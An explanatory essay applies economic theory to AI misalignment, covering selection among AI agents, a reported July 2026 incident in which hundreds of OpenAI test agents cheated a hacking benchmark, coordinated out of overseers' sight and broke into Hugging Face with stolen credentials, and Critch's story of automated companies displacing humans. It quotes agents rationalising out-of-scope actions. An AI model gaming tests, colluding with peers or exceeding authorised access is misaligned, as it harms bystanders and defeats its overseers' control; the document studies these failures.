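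Yet Chassang also writes that this failure is "not fundamentally different" from the way competition already selects business practices that don't serve human welfare. A brewery that gives half its profits to charity has less to invest than its rival. Economists have compared markets to natural selection since at least 1950, when Armen Alchian argued that the firms we observe are those that made enough profit to survive, whatever their owners were trying to do.

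The economic account also explains why the farms can't fix the problem themselves. The number of farms is fixed, so investment only decides who wins the next one. If every farm sent half its beer to humans, each would win as many new farms on average as if nobody sent anything. Humans would gain and no farm would lose, so the selfish outcome is inefficient and the farms face a collective action problem. A tax of half of every farm's beer would solve this, but Chassang assumes that humans no longer control the economy, so nobody can collect it. The boycott has to enforce the contributions instead.

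In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), humans still own the firms and buy the goods. The firms use machines that produce both consumer goods and new machines. The software in each machine determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines, which inherit the same software. Some machines build slightly too many copies of themselves.

If buyers can see exactly what software a machine contains, the market eliminates types of machine that produce too few consumer goods, because they sell for less and firms use fewer of them. If buyers can judge a machine only by an imperfect signal of its performance, the efficient outcome becomes unstable. Ely and Szentes show that in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. This holds for any imperfect signal, however accurate.

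The reason is that small deviations are much harder to detect than large ones. Let d be the extra output a machine puts into copying itself. Its reproductive advantage grows in proportion to d, while the penalty the market imposes shrinks faster than d when d is small. Suppose, for illustration, that the advantage is d and the penalty is 20d². A machine with d = 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it dies out. One with d = 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002, so it spreads. Once machines like it are the norm, another small deviation can spread in the same way.

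Pinter's agents also divert resources, but their aims stay fixed, whereas here the market changes which aims are common. Even so, economists already have concepts for this case, hidden information on the buyers' side and an extreme market failure as the result. Ely and Szentes describe where the process ends but not how long it takes, and a very small advantage may take a long time to matter. Engineers could also interrupt the process by replacing the machines' software.

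### When selection favours helping humans

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that competition will favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* replies that humans do most of the selecting and can choose docile and obedient systems, much as breeders do with animals. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

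In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give an example in which selection rewards good conduct. Suppose that in 80% of generations an environment rewards copies of an agent for finishing a task, and in the other 20% it rewards them for following a rule of conduct. Copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. If all copies always put the task first, they die out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The family of copies that grows fastest in the long run follows the rule 20% of the time. But if the environment rewards only finished tasks, selection removes attention to conduct. Farms that share with humans are in this second kind of environment, unless other farms refuse to trade with farms that don't share.

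Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether humans could provide the reward themselves. In their model, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure sometimes hits all copies of an AI system at once, and humans can help copies recover. Helping humans costs a copy some growth in normal times but makes it more likely to get help after a shock, so it works like an insurance premium. If humans offer no other reward, the fastest-growing family of copies spends this share of its actions on helping humans:

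p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − q + k)/(2q − 1)

p is the chance of a shock, and c is what a copy gives up to help. Humans rescue a helpful copy with chance q and an unhelpful one with chance 1 − q. k is the copies' ability to recover on their own, as a fraction of what humans can do for them. If the result is negative, the copies don't help at all.

With a shock in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, the share is 20% if humans never make mistakes and the copies can't recover alone. It falls to about 8% if humans get one rescue in ten wrong, and to zero if humans make no mistakes but the copies are about a fifth as good at recovery as humans are. Depending on people therefore doesn't automatically lead AI systems to treat them well. The people also have to be able to tell which systems were helpful.

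Telling them apart takes effort, and the better behaviour that results benefits everyone, including people who made no effort. This makes it a public good, which people tend to provide too little of unless they can share the cost. So the humans in Lo and Zhao's model face a collective action problem of their own. Governments already deal with such problems by using taxes to pay food and aircraft inspectors.

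### Copying, inspecting and designing principles

AI changes this kind of selection because an agent can pass on its principles word for word, while a brewery that opens a second site has to train new staff and loses some of its habits. Exact copying helps harmful habits spread, as with the trained sales models. It also lets an operator who still controls the farms reset them all to their original principles, which nobody could do with the culture of 100 breweries. In the worked example, resetting every farm after every sixth round would keep non-sharers below 40%, even if a new one appeared right after each reset.

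Inspection matters because boycotts only work if a farm can recognise a selfish partner. Chassang points out that designers can choose whether AI agents see each other's principles, a choice that doesn't exist for people or animals. But reading those principles may not be enough. Anthropic publishes much of the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, and Chassang notes that outsiders would still find it hard to check that every decision follows it, especially without seeing trade secrets. In Ely and Szentes' model, even a small remaining uncertainty undoes the good outcome.

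The most surprising advice for designers choosing agents' principles is to compare whole populations rather than single agents. The economy that started with pragmatic farms, which send 30% of their beer to humans, gave humans far more than the one that started with altruists, which send half. But someone who tested single farms in a selfish population would prefer the altruist. Thinking of alignment as a property of the group leads a designer to compare populations instead. The pragmatic farms' rule came from evolutionary game theory, which economists and biologists developed together, and it resembles the economist William Nordhaus's proposal that countries which cut emissions should penalise trade with those that don't.

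Such rules need an economy with many independent traders, because a company that grew both barley and hops could ignore any boycott. The rules also don't have to serve humans. Sellers who wanted to keep prices high could have their agents refuse to deal with any firm that supplies a discounter or lacks the same rule. By the end of Chassang's simulations, farms had largely stopped sharing their beer but were still turning down many trades.

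## The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done and why. METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on their work.

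The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. Under OpenAI's instructions, an agent would fail if it got in any other way. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into as intended, which means many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of them, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

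The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct string for any task, and OpenAI's scoring would have given them full marks for it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would also examine the record of their work and disqualify cheats. They spent days trying to fool this check, though OpenAI hadn't set one up.

The attack grew out of this effort. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials, and others hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. Early the next day, about 20% of the group was taking part. After one agent made a breakthrough, the share rose above 90%. The agents reached private database records and repositories. Most of the group stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

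### What the agents wrote about scope and peers

The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Großmann quotes another, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR found no agent that concluded OpenAI intended the attack as part of the task.

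Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials.

METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
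|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents were after a better score, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others when they joined. The numbers are rough, because METR had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. The AI agents that did the analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information.

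### An injured bystander and a broken instruction

The harm to Hugging Face is an externality, because Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision to run the test. The same is true of the harm to a customer of the cloud company Modal, since the agents also took over computing space that the customer had rented. The standard remedy is liability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolating the agents better costs OpenAI $2 million and lowers the expected damage by $1 million for OpenAI and $5 million for everyone else. OpenAI saves $1 million by skipping the isolation if it can ignore the damage to others, but gains $4 million by installing it if it has to pay for that damage.

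Under a negligence rule, OpenAI would have to pay only if it had been careless given what it could have known. Agents had already exchanged messages in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and repaired a weakness before resuming the tests on 7 July. METR didn't assess whether these precautions were adequate.

But externalities usually persist because they benefit somebody. A factory pollutes because it sells what it makes, and Pigou's drivers crowd the narrow road because it is never slower. OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could hack within the rules, so attacking another company didn't help it. A toll makes drivers choose the narrow road less often, but OpenAI hadn't chosen the attack, so a fine could only make it spend more on controlling its agents. The externality explains why OpenAI may have spent too little on control,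 but it doesn't explain why the agents needed to be controlled.

Whether the attack was misalignment depends on the relation between OpenAI and its agents. The agents clearly departed from a target that OpenAI had set beforehand. OpenAI had told them to use one weakness and had tried to keep them apart. This is misalignment in the narrow sense, and would have been even if the agents had cheated without touching Hugging Face. Großmann points out that both OpenAI and METR now classify unauthorised behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm.

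The agents had some excuses. Their task was to hack something, many of them couldn't succeed honestly, and they may have mistaken messages from other agents for instructions. This helps explain why they broke the rule, but their own words show that they often knew they were breaking it.

All the agents worked for one owner, so whatever went wrong among them wasn't a market failure. The agents had nothing of their own to trade, and economists would count gains and losses to OpenAI and other people, not an agent's test score. If two agents got in each other's way, OpenAI bore the loss and could give both new orders. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because giving orders is sometimes cheaper than bargaining. So the economics that might explain the agents' behaviour is the theory of what happens inside firms.

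### Why nobody left the work to others

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each person works. Suppose ten people share their income equally, and an extra hour of work by one of them earns the team $100 but takes effort which that person values at $30. The person who works the extra hour gets only $10 of the $100, so nobody works it. Yet if everyone did, each would get $100 for $30 worth of effort. In a team of 1,200, each person's share of the $100 would be about eight cents. Holmström showed that dividing the income differently among the members generally can't solve this problem, but that an outsider who withholds income when the team falls short can.

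The agents did the opposite of what this theory predicts. A free-rider would have used the others' discoveries while working only on its own task. METR noticed no such free-riding, although agents did prefer work that also helped with their own tasks. They shared discoveries freely, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would help the others learn about the scorer.

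A small change makes the theory fit better. Suppose that an agent has a chance p of passing its own task and would lose it by volunteering. The experiment would allow G more of the other agents to pass, on average. If the agent gives each of these successes a weight w compared with its own, it volunteers when

w · G > p

Holmström's team members have a w of zero, so they never volunteer if they have anything to lose. An agent with even a small positive w volunteers once p is close to zero. This matches much of what METR describes. Many of the volunteers believed that they had disqualified themselves or had little time left. One had plenty of time left but thought it was disqualified, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that invented one kind of experiment cancelled its own because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed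 the value of what the others would learn.

Economists often include such weights when they study families or charities, so an economic account can accommodate concern for others. But the theory doesn't predict how large w is or explain where it comes from. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour. METR didn't investigate this. If it is true, the same tendency to collaborate that makes agents useful on authorised work also led them to help each other in the attack.

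Jean Tirole's 1986 theory of collusion inside firms fits the case more closely. In it, a supervisor and a worker can collude against the owner, for example by hiding bad results. The usual remedies are to keep them apart and to reward whoever reports the other. Both apply to AI agents. OpenAI tried to keep its agents apart, and a developer could also train agents to report unauthorised messages to a human. However, Tirole's colluders pay each other for silence, so the owner can prevent collusion by offering more than the bribe is worth. METR saw very few explicit exchanges of favours, so there were few bribes for a reward to outbid.

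The agents were also more alike than human staff are. If someone proposed a break-in to 1,200 employees, some would probably object or call the police. When nearly all the agents are copies of one model, most are likely to react the same way. Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Their similarity may also have helped them communicate, since METR noticed that agents understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. However, similarity also makes correction easier, because retraining one model changes the behaviour of all its future copies.

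### What the group added

The agents started looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, so the group didn't create their misalignment, but it did make them more capable. METR thinks that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. One agent acted as an organiser and at times sent about a tenth of all assignments. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work traceable to it. The agents also had rules for managing shared resources, such as asking others to hold off or giving them a chance to veto a plan, but these didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

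In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen and colleagues found that groups of agents met business goals better than single agents did, but ethical criteria worse. Großmann cites the paper as evidence of risks that arise between agents. The attack on Hugging Face only superficially resembles this result. In the consultancy scenarios, agents with narrow jobs didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal, while OpenAI's agents often considered the ethics of the attack and carried on. A manager could fix this in the consultancy by telling one agent to review every proposal for ethical problems, but the same step would have done less to stop the attack, because OpenAI's agents already knew what was wrong with it.

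It is harder to tell whether the group also weakened the agents' restraint. "Peers doing it" suggests that it did. Chassang compares the attack to the spread of ideas, in which successful agents persuaded others to join them. In the farming game, an agent's principles spread when it wins new farms. But the jump in participation from 20% to over 90% came after a breakthrough that made the attack look more useful. Agents may have joined because of the breakthrough, because others were joining, or both. An experiment could separate the two by giving agents the same impossible task and breakthrough, but telling only half of them that others have joined. If the agents who were told joined more often, the group would be changing what its members are willing to do as well as what they can do.

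### An economic model of diversion

Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents imposing costs on other firms. In Pinter's model, where agents can divert their firms' AI capacity to an unauthorised task, each agent maximises

m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b)

The table explains the symbols and gives the values from one of Pinter's illustrations.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the illustration |
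|---|---|---|
| A | The AI capacity that the firm has installed | 1 |
| b | The part of it that the agent diverts | The agent's choice |
| a = A − b | The part left for useful work | 1 − b |
| Π | The firm's profit before any common loss | Depends on a and on wages |
| f(b) | The agent's score from the unauthorised task | 0.023 · log(1 + b/0.1) |
| X | Capacity diverted across all firms | Equal to b, because the firms are alike |
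| q(X) | The probability of a loss that hits all firms | 1 − e^(−5X) |
| m(X) | The share of profit that humans expect to keep | 1 − 0.99 · q(X), because a loss destroys 99% of output |

The departure from the owner's intentions enters through f(b) and the harm to others through X, which each agent takes as given.

An agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost it as much in expected profit as it adds to its score:

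m(X) · 0.2/a^0.8 = 0.023/(0.1 + b)

The left side, 0.2/a^0.8, is the profit that one more unit of useful capacity would earn. It is the derivative of the economy's output, which is a^0.2 when the number of workers is fixed. The right side is the score gained by diverting one more unit.

Prices limit how much the agents divert. If they all divert more, firms have less AI doing useful work, so they want fewer workers and pay lower wages. Useful AI is then scarce and the workers it needs cost less, so useful work earns more at the margin. Pinter calls this price discipline, and it depends on the agents caring about profit as well as their score.

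Risk has the opposite effect. More diversion makes a common loss more likely, so humans expect to keep a smaller share of the profit. The agent's score is unaffected, because the agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive compared with diversion. This feedback would disappear if a loss reduced the agent's score in the same proportion as the profit.

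In this example, there are three equilibria when the probability of a loss depends on how much capacity the agents divert, but there would be only one if that probability never changed. With no risk at all, the agents would divert about 1.4% of their capacity. Pinter gives the levels of diversion, and the rest of the table follows from the equations. Human consumption would be 1 if the agents diverted nothing.

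| Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Marginal profit from useful work | Share of profit humans expect to keep | Expected marginal profit, equal to the marginal score | Expected human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.205 | 86% | 0.176 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.284 | 18% | 0.051 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 1.049 | 2.3% | 0.024 | 0.015 |

Price discipline is strong in the last row, where useful work earns about five times as much at the margin as it does in the first row. But humans expect to keep only 2.3% of it, so the agents still gain by diverting most of the capacity.

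The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. If agents expect a diversion of 20%, their choices produce a diversion of about 17%. If they then expect 17%, the result is lower again, and so on down to 3%. If they expect 50%, the result is about 56%, and it climbs from there to 87%. Pinter uses these steps to describe how expectations might adjust, not how a real economy would move. Still, agents with the same aims can end up at 3% or 87%, depending on what they first expect.

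The outcome also depends on how strongly the agents care about the score, which has a weight of 0.023 in f(b) here. Below a weight of about 0.0167, the agents divert nothing, although they still value the score. Between 0.0167 and 0.020, no diversion and heavy diversion are both possible. Above about 0.027, the good equilibrium disappears and only heavy diversion remains. A slight worsening of the agents' aims can therefore have a very large effect if it pushes the weight past 0.027.

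### The model and the attack compared

Pinter's model includes key features of the attack but mostly gets the mechanisms wrong. OpenAI's agents pursued a score that was worth nothing to their owner, and others bore part of the harm. But there is no sign that the agents cared about OpenAI's profits, so prices couldn't have restrained them. They cheated because many of them had no honest way to pass, not because they expected a common loss. The model leaves out the possibility that an agent can't pass honestly.

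The agents in the main version of the model also choose separately, while OpenAI's agents organised themselves. In an extension, Pinter lets one controller direct the agents of many firms, for example a company that provides AI to all of them. The controller values the combined profits and scores of these firms and recognises two effects that a single agent ignores. Useful work raises the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive, but diversion also makes a common loss more likely for all of them.

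At the 3% equilibrium above, a controller that served a tenth of all firms would value marginal useful work 4% less because of wages and 144% more because of risk, or about 2.4 times as much overall as a separate agent would. If diversion affected the risk of a loss only a fiftieth as much, the wage effect would be larger than the risk effect, and the controller would divert slightly more than a separate agent.

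So putting agents under common control can reduce the harm they do, much as a large navigation company would account for the congestion its users cause each other. But the controller considers only the firms it serves. OpenAI's agents looked after the scores of others in their group, which didn't include Hugging Face.

### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Pinter also asks whether firms install the right amount of AI capacity. With a single sector, they generally install too much, because each firm ignores three things that happen when all of them expand:

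- Wages rise, which leads the agents to divert more.
- A common loss becomes more likely, which gives the agents another reason to divert.
- The loss itself destroys part of what everyone has produced.

In Pinter's example, firms choose a capacity of 1. At that point, another unit costs 0.200 and benefits society by only 0.141. Human welfare would be highest with a capacity of about 0.86.

The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want both. In Pinter's example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents only 0.25%. When device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work in software then pays better, and the software agents divert less. The table shows the per-unit effects of a small change in each sector.

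| Sector | Effect of more capacity on total diversion | Effect of more capacity on human welfare | Effect of a charge on capacity on human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.634 | −0.066 | +0.029 |
| Devices | −0.021 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

A regulator who charged only device makers would therefore slightly reduce welfare. The same charge on both sectors still raises welfare by 0.022, because the gain in software outweighs the loss in devices. When Pinter varied how much the agents cared about their scores, a small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases, and an equal charge on both sectors did so in all 27. The reversal also disappears if consumers can easily replace software with devices.

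Owners can also pay for checks that weaken the agent's interest in the score, such as hidden tests. Getting every firm to check more doesn't always help, because more useful work raises wages, which offsets some of the gain. But in the model, human welfare rises if firms move a little more money from AI capacity to checking than they would choose to on their own. Seeing both the wage effects and what the checks do to an agent's aims requires thinking about markets and agents together.

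None of these numbers come from real firms. To choose more realistic values for the single-sector version, Pinter asked language models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to imagine 10,000 software firms over a year. The language models' central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly probability of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Each of the 12 sets of central answers leads to only one equilibrium.

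Pinter points out that low diversion was largely an assumption supplied by the language models, not a result of the calculation. The models also proposed 36 other scenarios, two of which lead to a common loss, with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. One of the four models Pinter asked was GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attackers ran on, so it isn't a neutral source on how much AI agents misbehave. There is no independent evidence to check its answers against.

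### Whether economics absorbs misalignment

Pinter's model shows that economists can include misalignment in their theories fairly easily. They have long used terms like f(b) for managers who spend the owners' money on private jets or on making the company too big. Once they add the term, they can use ordinary tools to study how it interacts with wages, prices and investment. Some of the results, such as the advice not to charge device makers alone, would be hard to reach otherwise.

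However, the term doesn't follow from the tools, and without it the agents would divert nothing. To justify including it, Pinter cites AI research on systems that exploit their tests, misread instructions or react to small changes in wording. Holmström's work with Paul Milgrom on pay for measurable tasks partly explains the term, because training rewards the scores that developers can measure. But it doesn't predict whether, or how strongly, a model will keep pursuing a score when it knows the owner wouldn't approve.

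The extra element in the model is misalignment in the narrow sense, between one agent and its owner. The model works without a separate concept of system-level misalignment. The gap between 3% and 87% is a property of the whole economy that nobody could discover by testing a single agent, but economists already call being stuck at 87% a coordination failure. The attack on Hugging Face likewise involved agents that broke their instructions, an owner that may have spent too little on control, and a bystander that was harmed.

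The agents' concern for each other is harder to classify. In Pinter's main model, no agent cares about another agent's score, so w is zero. A positive w doesn't violate any instruction by itself, and OpenAI may have wanted it. Developers also can't detect it by testing agents one at a time, because an agent tested alone has no other agent to help. To measure it, a developer has to put several agents together, give some of them a reason to cheat and see how many of the others help.

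## Critch's story of automated companies

OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could stop them and retrain the model they ran on. In March 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagined an economy in which nobody has that power. His LessWrong post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI causes human extinction, although no single person, company or machine is responsible. "Multipolar" means that many parties, rather than just one, have powerful AI. In the comments, other researchers argued with Critch about whether such a disaster would be a failure of alignment or of bargaining.

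### The production web

The main story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so most companies automate more and more of their management.

The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly trade with each other. Some mine materials, some build, and some run robot factories that can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they used for audits.

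Meanwhile, people get plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because antitrust cases mostly depend on showing that consumers are worse off. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, for anyone to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

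Critch then tells other versions of the story, which differ in their details but end the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In a much faster version, programs that broker deals for a new digital currency have agreements with almost every major company by day 150, and other programs later win people over with free houses.

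### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, and explains it with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI, so that aligning or shutting down a single system or company wouldn't be enough.

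A robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. In the production web, this mechanism is competition, since a company that automates too slowly loses business until it speeds up or closes. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent with its own aims.

Both properties are familiar from economics. On Pigou's two roads, it doesn't matter which drivers take which road, and if a few leave the narrow one, it becomes faster and drivers return to it. A robust agent-agnostic process is much like a stable equilibrium in which the participants are interchangeable. The new name encourages people to look for whatever restores a system after a participant deviates. It also supports the forecast that automation will push people out whichever jobs are automated first, but an economist who studied competition between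 firms could have predicted the same thing.

The control loop may also be weaker than the story requires. A reviewer who otherwise admired the post objected that its companies always make the most efficient change available, while real large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can turn against automation.

Critch calls the remedy mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead people to a good result while each pursues their own aims. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Critch wants rules that reward cooperation and reduce the pressure to produce. He also thinks some robust processes could protect people, such as a market where private regulators compete to offer better ways of controlling AI.

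Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, used economic terms even more directly. He wrote in the comments that one should look at a market's structure, including its monopolies, regulation and unions, instead of at what particular firms do. He thought multipolar failure would most likely come about through particular kinds of market failure that may require new grounds for antitrust enforcement.

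### Whether the companies' AI systems are misaligned

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, replied that the AI systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they don't serve their own users' and owners' goals. She accepted that having many AI systems could create further problems. Systems serving different owners could end up in a tragedy of the commons. Aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones that companies had already deployed, so making a system safe mustn't make it much less capable.

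Critch asked for a decision in the story that showed a system was misaligned with its owner. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, pointed to the companies' goals. Critch had written that each company roughly maximises production in its industry, and that its true objectives are opaque parameters left over from early training. Christiano asked why a company would have such a goal if it were aligned with its shareholders. Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to accept "misaligned".

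Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and he worries that small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. For example, if each decision by an AI chief executive independently has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable to the board, the chance that 10,000 decisions are all acceptable is only 37%.

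Christiano didn't object to treating alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story were more than slightly misaligned. They had identified actions that would be much better for their owners and didn't take them. He argued that a system that takes your property and won't give it back when you ask is a central example of misalignment.

Soon afterwards Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he called similar to Critch's story in many ways. Its machines seek results that people will approve of in hindsight. Some run a Ponzi scheme or invent a factory's earnings, and others hack cameras so that the pictures look happy. People lose control in this story too, but Christiano says that every machine in it is misaligned, so the remedy is to change what individual machines are trying to do.

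In the earlier part of Critch's story, boards give up their oversight to keep pace with rivals, and an AI system that obeys them hasn't departed from any target. In the later part, companies use up the drinking water. Any board would have ruled this out if asked beforehand, so systems that do it knowingly are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an alignment newsletter, thought the story needs both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and that fixing either would make it implausible, and Critch agreed.

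Critch rarely uses the word "misalignment" for the system as a whole. He wrote that if he had to use the language of alignment, he would call the production web misaligned with human culture, although each part is aligned well enough for the people who deal with it to let it continue. He recommends work on subjects such as fairness, transparency and interaction between many AI systems, but he wouldn't call it alignment research.

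### When a higher share price hurts the shareholder

Christiano assumed that an aligned company would benefit its shareholders. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced AI, asked in another comment whether companies have that goal even today. Companies are generally supposed to maximise their share value, and a company can raise its share value while harming its shareholders, for example by poisoning the place where one of them lives, trapping customers who also own its shares, or destroying a competitor in which its shareholders have also invested.

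Suppose a woman owns one millionth of a chemical company. The company becomes $500 million more valuable by polluting her town's water, so her shares gain $500, but she would have paid $2,000 to keep the water clean. An AI chief executive told to maximise the share price would pollute the water and be perfectly aligned with its instructions. Economists know this problem too. In 2017 Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare instead of their market value, partly because shareholders care about things like pollution as well as money.

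Drexler's point means that Critch's story requires less disobedience from AI systems than Christiano thought. An AI system whose target is the share price can meet that target and still do its owners a lot of harm. However, few investors would pay much for shares in a company that was about to kill them, so Drexler's point explains pollution better than extinction.

### How boards give up their own oversight

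Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would already have given up most of these conversations. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The directors then notice that the meetings slow the company down, and tell the AI to act without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

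Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each earn $100 million a year, and each board reviews the decisions of its AI chief executive. If only one company stops its reviews, it moves faster and takes $20 million of business from the other nine. If only one company continues its reviews, it loses $20 million of business to the others. If all ten do the same thing, nobody gains or loses business. Each company that stops also adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost every company $500 million, so every company's expected loss rises by $5 million a year. The disaster could start with an honest mistake that a review would have caught.

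The table shows what one company can expect to earn, in millions of dollars.

| What the other nine do | It continues its reviews | It stops its reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All continue | 100 | 115 |
| All stop | 35 | 50 |

If only this company stops, it earns $100 million plus $20 million in extra business, minus an expected loss of $5 million from the disaster, for a total of $115 million. If only this company continues, it loses $20 million of business and expects to lose another $45 million because the other nine have raised the risk, which leaves $35 million. Each company therefore earns $15 million more by stopping, whatever the others do. But when all ten stop, the extra business disappears, the expected loss from the disaster rises to $50 million each, and every company earns half of the $100 million it would have earned if all ten had continued.

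This is a collective action problem, like overfishing in the bay. A charge of more than $15 million on each company that stopped its reviews would solve it, and so would an enforceable agreement. The problem can arise even if every AI system obeys. A warning from the AI chief executive wouldn't change a board's decision, because the directors can already see the figures in the table.

Christiano wasn't satisfied with this account. He thought that a system is misaligned if it keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the directors really want, however the drift began. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work a review takes. If a few people could fix the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition caused most of the harm. If a review took a large share of the effort spent on training it, Christiano's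 description would fit better.

### Whether companies that serve people must lose

Christiano also asked why the story should change when aligned AI systems replace human traders. He argued that people already compete to produce more, and those who produce more gain influence, but most of what they make eventually goes to something that people want. Critch accepted the comparison and said he thinks people are already on a slippery slope, mentioning workers who feel that their employers use them for purposes unrelated to their values. He also thinks that companies whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also have other goals.

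The strength of this tendency depends on how much wealth people lose by wanting something else. Christiano imagined that everyone else saves 99% of their income while he saves 95% and spends the rest on what he values. He estimated that his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is smaller, about 31%. Taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

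The same point applies to the farming game. The sharing farms in the simplified version would have lost their majority after 90 rounds instead of seven if they had given humans 5% of their beer instead of half. A rich economy could support people well on a small share of its output, so competition would take a long time to drive out owners who insisted on that share. Christiano was more worried about war, or about owners losing their property rights.

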